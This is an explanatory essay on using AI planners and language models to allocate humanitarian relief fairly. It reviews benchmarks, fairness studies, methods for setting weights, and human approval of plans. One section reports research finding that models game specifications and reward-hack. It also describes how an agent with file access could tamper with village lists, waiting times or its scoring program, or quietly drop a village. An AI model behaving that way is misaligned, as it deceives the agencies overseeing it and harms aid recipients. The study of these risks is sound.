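Agreement among many models makes a bad ration less likely, but an agency can't tell from that agreement how often to expect one. In June 2025, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues proposed a method that lets an agency know this, under certain assumptions, in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*.

The method keeps some of the data out of training, measures the model's errors on them, and adds a safety margin based on those errors. For example, if the error is below 0.1 for about 90% of the rations in the held-out data, a ration that must reach 0.5 needs a predicted score of at least 0.6. The margin can also vary, so that it is larger where the model is less certain.

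In their food-basket test, Ovalle and colleagues sorted rations into four categories of palatability and allowed only the top two. They trained their model on 2,300 rations and held back 200. They ran the optimiser 100 times with different food prices, aiming for a truly acceptable ration at least 90% of the time. Their method reached this target, but a single model without a margin and groups of five or ten models did not. Ration costs differed by only about 1% between methods.

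The guarantee assumes that the model is no more likely to misclassify rations that pass the safety check than rations in general, and an optimiser could break this assumption. Ovalle and colleagues found that it held approximately in their tests, but they acknowledge that it could fail elsewhere. A poor model can also need such a wide margin that no ration passes. Even a 90% guarantee allows one ration in ten to be unacceptable, which may be tolerable for taste but not for a learned limit on how long people can safely go without water.

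The true scores in this test came from another neural network, again not from people. A relief agency would need ratings from the people who will eat the food, and their tastes may change after a month of the same ration.

### How language models divide resources

An agency can give a language model an objective in ordinary words, but it then has to find out how the model interprets them. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models distribute mathematics problems and factual questions among 12 smaller language models. The tasks came in 63 sets of 50.

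The researchers counted each task as a benefit to whoever received it. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the tasks received, and efficiency as correct answers relative to their cost. They multiplied the two to get an overall score. They also tested simple rules without a language model.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
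| Rule: best results so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.525 | 48.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

The first two rules beat all 20 models, and random choice beat 15 of them. But a rule that chose among the six best performers scored lower than every model.

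Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models had a strong utilitarian tendency, because they favoured productive recipients at the expense of equality. This is only partly convincing. Every model was more efficient and less fair than random choice, but none reached 60% of the efficiency of the rule that favoured the best results, so a determined utilitarian would have done much better. Some of the highest-ranked chat models relied too heavily on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their actual results.

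The comparison may also be unfair to the models. They saw only the last three rounds of history, while the rules used running totals.

Small changes in the instructions affected who got the work. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain its choice in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. The researchers also tried to persuade ten of the models to be fairer. Promising a reward for equal shares, or threatening a penalty for unequal ones, raised fairness by 0.08 on average. Appeals to evidence or values raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03. With Claude Sonnet 4, a threat raised fairness by 0.23 and cut efficiency by about a quarter.

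All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The larger problem for relief planners is that the test defines efficiency as giving tasks to the recipients who are best at them. Relief does the most good when it goes to the people in greatest need, so a model could do well on this test and still be bad at choosing which village should get water.

#### Do models judge fairness as people do?

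*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026) compared language models with 150 people who had judged whether their own share of a treasure was fair. In each example, four pirates divided ten items, and the person or model knew how much each item was worth to them. Each model answered the same ten questions as each person, about 1,500 in all.

The models in the main comparison gave the same answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, agreed 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. Agreement was highest for very large or very small shares, on which people also tended to agree with one another.

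The wording of the question had a large effect. Some participants had to say whether their share was acceptable. Others could keep their share or swap it with another pirate's, and the researchers took keeping it to mean that the participant found it fair.

| Participant | Share acceptable | Kept share when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |
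| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

People were much more willing to call a share acceptable than to keep it when they could swap. GPT-5.6-Terra answered the two questions in nearly the same way, and DeepSeek-R1 was more willing to keep a share than to call it acceptable. Models also tended to set a higher standard than people did. They nearly always accepted a division in which they preferred nobody else's share to their own, but often rejected divisions that met only weaker standards of fairness, which people accepted about half the time.

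Making a model stricter about fairness doesn't make it safer, because a perfectly fair division often doesn't exist when goods can't be split, and a strict model may reject a workable division that the people it represents would accept. Han and colleagues trained two models on the human answers to make their responses more like people's. One mostly learned to repeat the most common answer, and the other became far less accurate on the questions about swapping.

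The researchers also replaced the pirates with refugees and the treasure with disaster-relief supplies. With few exceptions, this did not systematically make the models more or less willing to call a share fair. But none of the study's definitions of fairness accounts for need, and the models judged their own shares rather than distributing aid to others. The human answers came mainly from the United States and Canada.

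One study found models too tolerant of inequality and the other found them too strict, but these findings need not conflict because the models had different roles. A model may reject less than a fair share for itself and still divide things unequally among others. An agency that wants to use a model as a planner should therefore test it in that role, with the exact instructions it will receive.

### Tests closer to relief work

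Even an explicit ethical rule may not determine how a model allocates resources. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two language-model agents negotiate over intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines and nursing hours for eight simulated patients. One agent used reference documents to follow an ethical framework, such as maximin or the utilitarian rule. In some runs, the other agent had instructions to favour certain demographic groups over patients with greater medical need.

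The first agent partly corrected the other's bias, and the final allocation could meet standards of fairness that neither agent would have met alone. But agents did not consistently optimise for the framework they were told to follow. A language model told to help the worst off may do something else, unlike a solver with a maximin objective, which will return a maximin plan if it can solve the problem. The study used LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which were already old when it appeared in April 2026.

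Language models may be more useful for working out what people need before a planner divides the supplies. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compared how 46 models and human experts sorted statements from 150 invented interviews with people affected by crises. It concluded that models could help agencies analyse far more interviews but could not replace human judgement.

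An agent can also recommend the right help while recording a person's needs incorrectly. In *HoosierHelp* (2026), language-model agents talked to simulated users and matched them with social services. The best agent chose exactly the right services in 67.5% of cases, but no agent got the search requirements exactly right in more than 38.75%. In relief work, such an error could do harm later. If the agent does not record that a family cannot collect its food, a planner relying on the record will treat a delivery to the nearest distribution point as enough.

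*DisasterBench* (2026) comes closer to relief planning, since it tests whether models can combine specialised tools into a workable disaster-response procedure. It describes its results as a diagnosis of the models' limitations rather than as evidence that they can manage disasters reliably on their own.

Relief planners also have to make supplies last, which may be harder than making a single good decision. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tested this skill by having models manage a simulated company and keep it solvent under uncertainty. Only one model, Qwen3.5-9B, kept the company going in most runs, and the models did far worse than human experts. Qwen3.5-9B did almost five times as well as a much larger model from the same family. The models date from early 2026, and running a company differs from relief work, but an aid agency that uses up its stock too early faces a similar problem.

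All of these tests used simulations or invented cases. Such tests can reveal weaknesses before anyone relies on a system, but they can't show how relief workers would use its advice or whether they would notice its mistakes.

### Specification gaming in current models

A model that understands its instructions may still look for an easier way to get a high score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models in eight environments where they could score well by doing something the designers did not want. All of them did so at least sometimes. Grok 4 had the highest rate and Claude models the lowest. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the behaviour. Common countermeasures applied during use reduced it but did not eliminate it.

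The study appeared in May 2026, so its rates may not hold for newer models. Still, it suggests that an agency can't assume a model that reasons better will follow the intended objective more faithfully.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used simple text-based worlds with two scores: one the model could see, and a hidden one that measured whether it behaved safely. In several of these worlds, leading models with no training on the task earned a high visible score but a low hidden one.

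In one world, the models also got a high hidden score, but only because they misunderstood the situation. A good test result can therefore be accidental, as the high satisfaction rate in Jin's simulations may have been.

The researchers then gave smaller models further reinforcement learning, which did not fix the problem. The models quickly found a strategy that earned a good visible score and settled on it before finding the safe one. Encouraging them to explore more did not help, nor did giving them a longer record of past moves. A relief planner could get stuck in the same way if it learned early that serving nearby villages gave a good score.

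Theory also gives a reason to expect such problems. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of reward hacking by coding agents, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost every substitute for a true objective is hackable. A substitute is hackable if a program can raise its score on the substitute while making the true outcome worse. In practice, a program may not find the loophole or may have no way to use it, so the proof doesn't mean that every program will do this.

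Language-model agents may have more ways to exploit a bad formula for suffering than a solver does. A solver can change only the decision variables its designers gave it, such as routes and quantities. A language model with access to an agency's files could also change the list of villages, the recorded waiting times or the program that calculates the score. An agency can prevent this by making those files read-only and calculating the score separately. Its staff would still have to compare the plan with the full list of villages, because a model could leave a village out of the plan without changing any file.

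## Who should set the weights, and how?

Even if an AI planner can't tamper with its formula, someone has to choose the numbers in it, such as the welfare weight of 3 that determines which village on the valley road gets help first. In most published models, the modeller chooses them. Gralla's *Human and Modeling Approaches for Humanitarian Transportation Planning* (2012) reports that earlier developers had simply assumed their weights and penalties, except for one estimate of deprivation cost for water. A modeller understands how a weight changes the plan, but has no special authority to decide whose thirst counts for more and rarely has to answer for the result.

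Donors also set weights, usually without writing them down. A donor who restricts money to one country gives everybody elsewhere a weight of zero for that money.

### Asking experienced logisticians

Gralla, Goentzel and Fine (2014) inferred weights from the choices of 18 experienced logisticians, who were trainers on a logistics response course and had almost 12 years' experience on average. Respondents imagined the first week after an earthquake in cold mountains, where shelter was the most urgent need, followed by health, water and sanitation, and food. They then chose between delivery plans that differed in five attributes. The method resembles the surveys used to price deprivation, but it values whole plans instead of individual waits.

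Gralla also surveyed 12 master's students in humanitarian logistics, who averaged about eight years' experience. The table shows how much each attribute contributed to the two groups' choices.

| Attribute | Range in the survey | Importance, trainers | Importance, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount delivered | 40% to 80% of requests | 33% | 24% |
| Priority by type of goods | Most urgent first, weighted mix or even mix | 21% | 18% |
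| Speed | Mostly days 1–3 to mostly days 4–7 | 18% | 15% |
| Priority by place | Most urgent first, weighted mix or even mix | 17% | 21% |
| Cost | $0.5 million to $3.5 million | 10% | 21% |

These percentages depend on the ranges. If the most expensive plan had cost $20 million, cost would probably have mattered more.

On average, both groups wanted to meet some less urgent needs alongside the most urgent ones, rather than afterwards. They preferred trucks with about 50% shelter items, 30% health supplies, 15% water and sanitation, and 5% food. They reasoned that a family with shelter but no sanitation may be safe from the cold but not from disease. They also preferred to send 70% of supplies to the most urgent places and 30% to the others. Leximin, which gives the worst off absolute priority, would conflict with these preferences.

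Gralla converted the trainers' answers into a formula that a planner can maximise. Once 60% of requests have been met, delivering another percentage point of the requested cargo adds 2.64 points to the score. Another $1 million of cost subtracts 3 points if the operation costs less than $2 million, and 20 points if it costs more. Spending up to $880,000 to deliver another percentage point of cargo would therefore raise the score below the $2 million mark, but the limit falls to about $130,000 above it. The limit changes at $2 million even though people's needs don't, partly because the survey tested only three costs and Gralla joined them with straight lines.

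The two groups also disagreed about cost. Trainers said that donors would pay whatever was necessary after a major emergency. Many of the students came from smaller organisations, for which $3.5 million a week was an extraordinary sum. The weight on cost therefore partly reflects how easily an organisation can raise money, which is a poor reason to value the same suffering differently.

The students' answers were also less reliable. When the survey repeated a choice between two plans, 89% of the trainers gave the same answer as before, but only half of the students did, the rate expected from random answers.

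Gralla asked experts because surveying recipients during an emergency is practically impossible and recipients may not realise how important sanitation is for preventing disease. But she acknowledges that experts may also be thinking about raising money from donors. The experts had a few days to answer online, so their answers don't show what they would choose under the time pressure of a real emergency.

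#### Why averaging doesn't settle a disagreement

Even two reliable experts' weights can be hard to combine. Suppose both give people in the large village a weight of 1, but one gives people in the small village a 1 and the other gives them a 9. The average for the small village is 5, above the threshold of 3, so the truck goes there first.

The experts could express the same opinions by fixing the small village's weight at 1. The large village's weights would then be 1 and 1/9, which average 5/9. The small village's relative weight falls to 1.8, which reverses the decision and sends the truck to the large village first, even though no expert's opinion has changed. An agency that averages weights should at least check whether the plan stays the same after such a change, and look at the plan each expert's own weights would produce.

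### Taking weights from a vulnerability index

An agency can avoid asking anyone by using official statistics. Alem (2021), in *Insights from vulnerability-driven optimisation for humanitarian logistics*, describes a model for 53 disaster-prone areas of Brazil that maximises

the sum of V × p × z over all areas, relief centres and periods.

V is the area's score on the Social Vulnerability Index, which combines data on poverty, gender, race, education and other characteristics. Here p is the area's share of the population, and z is the fraction of its people who receive aid. The table compares this plan with one that gives every area the same V. It shows the most vulnerable area and a much less vulnerable one.

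| Area | Budget cut | Needs met without the index | Needs met with the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudeste Rio-Grandense | 60% | 57% | 100% |
| Sudeste Rio-Grandense | 80% | 27% | 72% |
| Central Espírito-Santense | 60% | 62% | 25% |
| Central Espírito-Santense | 80% | 33% | 24% |

With the 60% cut, the seven most vulnerable areas received everything they needed. Alem concludes that the approach usually helps vulnerable areas without making service much worse elsewhere. That conclusion is hard to accept for Central Espírito-Santense, where the share of needs met fell by more than half.

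The index ranks places by vulnerability, but the model also needs weights that set how much more one place should count than another. Alem took logarithms of the original scores to make them all positive and less spread out. This can change the weights drastically without changing the ranking, so a technical step can settle a moral question that nobody has considered. If two areas score 100 and 10, a person in the first counts ten times as much as a person in the second. After taking logarithms to base 10, the scores are 2 and 1, so the person in the first counts only twice as much. With the original scores, the planner would help one person in the first area over nine in the second, but with the transformed scores it would help the nine.

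Alem's second model uses a poverty gap, which measures how far people's incomes fall below a poverty line. If 20% of people earn half the poverty-line income, 10% earn a quarter of it and everyone else is above the line, the gap is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.175. The gap ranged from 0.082 in the state of Santa Catarina to 0.495 in Maranhão. The income shortfall is therefore about six times as large in Maranhão, but a litre of water doesn't necessarily do six times as much good there.

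Agencies can calculate both measures before a disaster. In the second model, seven of the ten poorest states received priority in all ten simulations, whatever the budget, so an agency could safely start preparing there. But the measures describe only conditions before a flood, and they don't show poor families in rich areas.

### What do affected people consider fair?

People who depend on aid may want a different distribution from the one planners consider fair. CALP Network's *Rethinking vulnerability, fairness, and CVA targeting* reports that 63% of cash and voucher recipients questioned in Somalia preferred smaller payments to more people over larger payments to fewer, even though this could reduce their own payments. In follow-up interviews, many said that fairness meant treating everyone equally, because almost everyone in their communities was vulnerable in some way.

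This view conflicts with the UN's practice of concentrating on the most severe needs, and planners who ignore it take a practical risk. Breugem, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Equity in health and humanitarian logistics* that culture, social bonds and experience shape people's preferences about who should get how much. Drawing on the Syrian and Rohingya refugee crises, they warn that distributions people see as unfair can cause tension and even conflict.

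Preferences about fairness can't determine every weight. If there is only enough water to keep half a camp alive, and nobody would survive on an equal share, doctors have to explain this before anyone votes for equal shares. Preferences about how to divide cash may also not apply to medicine, because a tenth of a course of antibiotics doesn't provide a tenth of the benefit.

Asking the community may still leave the people in greatest need unheard. ICTD, a research centre on tax and development, warns in its policy advice on Haiti that donors who respond to the loudest local voices may follow the preferences of richer people. Elites or armed groups may take control of municipal channels, and people in a conflict may say what is safe rather than what they believe. An agency can reduce these risks by interviewing people privately and sampling those who are not on its aid lists, but it may not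 have time to do this after a disaster.

### A food charity lets people build the rule

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue sends surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. A single dispatcher sometimes handled more than 100 donations a day, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe the year they spent helping 23 people design an algorithm to share the food more fairly. The participants were staff members, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations.

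Participants first chose between pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in factors such as travel time, poverty and time since the last donation. A program used 40 to 50 of these choices to learn each person's weights. Many participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who compared the two versions, ten preferred the learned weights and five preferred their own rules.

The method used to set the weights could change them. One staff member's written rules favoured poorer areas, but her choices put more weight on travel time because making them reminded her of daily operations. She eventually selected the version based on her choices. An agency that wanted to change what happened on busy days could reasonably have preferred the version based on her rules.

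#### How the models voted

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With ten recipients, first place earns nine points from each vote, second place eight, and last place none. All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

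The Borda rule can overrule a majority. If the staff's 46 votes put pantry A first and pantry B last, while the other 54 put B first and A second, A gets 846 points and B gets 486. This may be a good compromise, because everybody ranks A first or second. But the rule gives a group a reason to rank its favorite's strongest rival last.

*WeBuildAI* argues that such manipulation is virtually impossible, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. The argument is less convincing for lasting characteristics such as size. A small pantry that gave extra weight to small organisations would favour itself in every vote, but its influence would be limited because eight recipient organisations shared 24 of the 100 votes.

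The larger problem is that the people who would eat the food had no vote. The researchers left them out partly because the charity had no contact details for them and partly because they had little experience of how the charity worked. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white.

#### The results and what happened next

The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini coefficient of donations per organisation fell from 0.68 to 0.42, and the median delivery distance from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The food also went to poorer areas. These gains may be somewhat exaggerated, because real organisations can refuse a donation, and the test only excluded those that were closed or didn't accept that type of food.

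Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes Suggested Nonprofits, a tool now in use that grew out of a partnership with one of the researchers. It removes unsuitable organisations and ranks the rest mainly by distance and time since their last donation, and a dispatcher makes the final choice. Those two factors are close to the ones that staff had weighted most heavily in the study. One volunteer had worried that staff gave too little weight to poverty, income and access to food, and the ranking includes none of these. The tool doesn't yet use local data on food insecurity because those data are incomplete. The description mentions no voting.

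Missing data are a good reason to leave a factor out, but participants may still conclude that their work made little difference. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultations without tangible results can cause participation fatigue.

Researchers can also choose a simple rule themselves. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes one for an Indiana programme that redirects rejected truckloads of food. The algorithm compares the food bank nearest the driver's starting point with the one nearest the destination and picks whichever has received less food per person served. In simulations for Indiana, drivers travelled only 12% further on average than on their best route through a food bank. No one voted on this rule, but a food bank could check it by hand, which is harder with 23 models and a weighted vote.

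Participation can improve an algorithm without determining what its weights should be. *Co-designing algorithms for governance* describes a tool for managing refugee camp supplies, which its developers changed after including knowledge from the field. It was still unclear whether the changes improved service to the camps.

Any method that asks people to choose between options limits what they can ask for. Someone choosing which of two villages gets water first can't answer that the agency should hire another truck. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the example of school places to argue that relying on individual preferences can hinder social justice.

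### Choosing a plan instead of a weight

An agency can postpone the choice of weights until it has seen the plans. A plan is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other plan improves on it in one goal without doing worse in another. The planner finds the efficient plans, and a person who is accountable for the decision chooses one. Suppose there are three:

| Plan | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
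| Quick | 10 h | 40 h |
| Middle | 16 h | 30 h |
| Equal | 20 h | 20 h |

A plan with an average wait of 18 hours and a longest wait of 35 would be ruled out, because Middle is better on both measures. None of the three plans can be ruled out on mathematical grounds.

A planner that minimises the average wait plus a fixed weight, w, times the longest wait would never choose Middle. It would choose Quick when w is below 0.5 and Equal when w is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, Quick and Equal both score 30 and Middle scores 31. A manager could still have a good reason to choose Middle. On the high-priority curve, cutting a wait from 40 hours to 30 saves $381 per person, while cutting it from 30 to 20 saves $115. Cutting the longest wait by ten hours may therefore justify a longer average wait, even if cutting it by another ten does not.

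The epsilon-constraint method can find Middle by minimising the average wait while capping the longest wait at 30 hours. The manager can then explain the decision in terms villagers would understand: everyone else waits somewhat longer so that nobody waits more than 30 hours.

This approach becomes harder with more goals, because there may be hundreds of efficient plans and someone has to shortlist them. A planner that showed only Quick and Equal would hide the compromise. In the Pittsburgh study, dispatchers would see the top 12 recipients, which often didn't include any group's first choice. Seven participants asked to see those first choices as well.

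A manager can also use efficient plans to hide favouritism. A manager under pressure from a governor could choose whichever plan serves the governor's district first and truthfully say that no other plan was better on every goal. One safeguard is to hide the names of places until the manager has chosen, but this prevents the manager from using useful local knowledge. Food Rescue Hero's *People over algorithms* gives the example of a dispatcher who knows that a homeless shelter is unusually full because of rain. Another safeguard is to show the names but require the manager to publish the rejected plans and the reason for the choice.

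### When the plan changes every hour

A person can compare three plans carefully once a day. If the planner produces new ones every hour, there are 168 choices a week, some of them in the middle of the night. Under similar pressure, a Pittsburgh dispatcher who handles 100 donations in eight hours has less than five minutes for each, including phone calls. Food Rescue Hero says that on busy days a donation might go to the first organisation to answer the phone, which favours those with enough staff to take calls.

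Frequent approval can also hide a decision that nobody would make openly. Suppose the planner proposes every hour to delay a remote village's water by another hour so that a truck can serve somewhere closer. The first delay costs only 57 cents per person on the high-priority curve. After 24 approvals, the village has gone without water for a day at a cost of $75 per person, although no one agreed to a 24-hour wait.

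The manager's choice would mean more if the manager set limits rather than choosing each new route. For example, the manager could decide each morning that nobody should wait more than 30 hours after their water runs out, however often the plan is revised. The planner could then change routes every hour within that limit. If a bridge collapsed and no plan could meet the limit, the planner would have to alert the manager, and only the manager could relax it. Trucks already on the road could continue while the manager decides, so that people don't wait longer.
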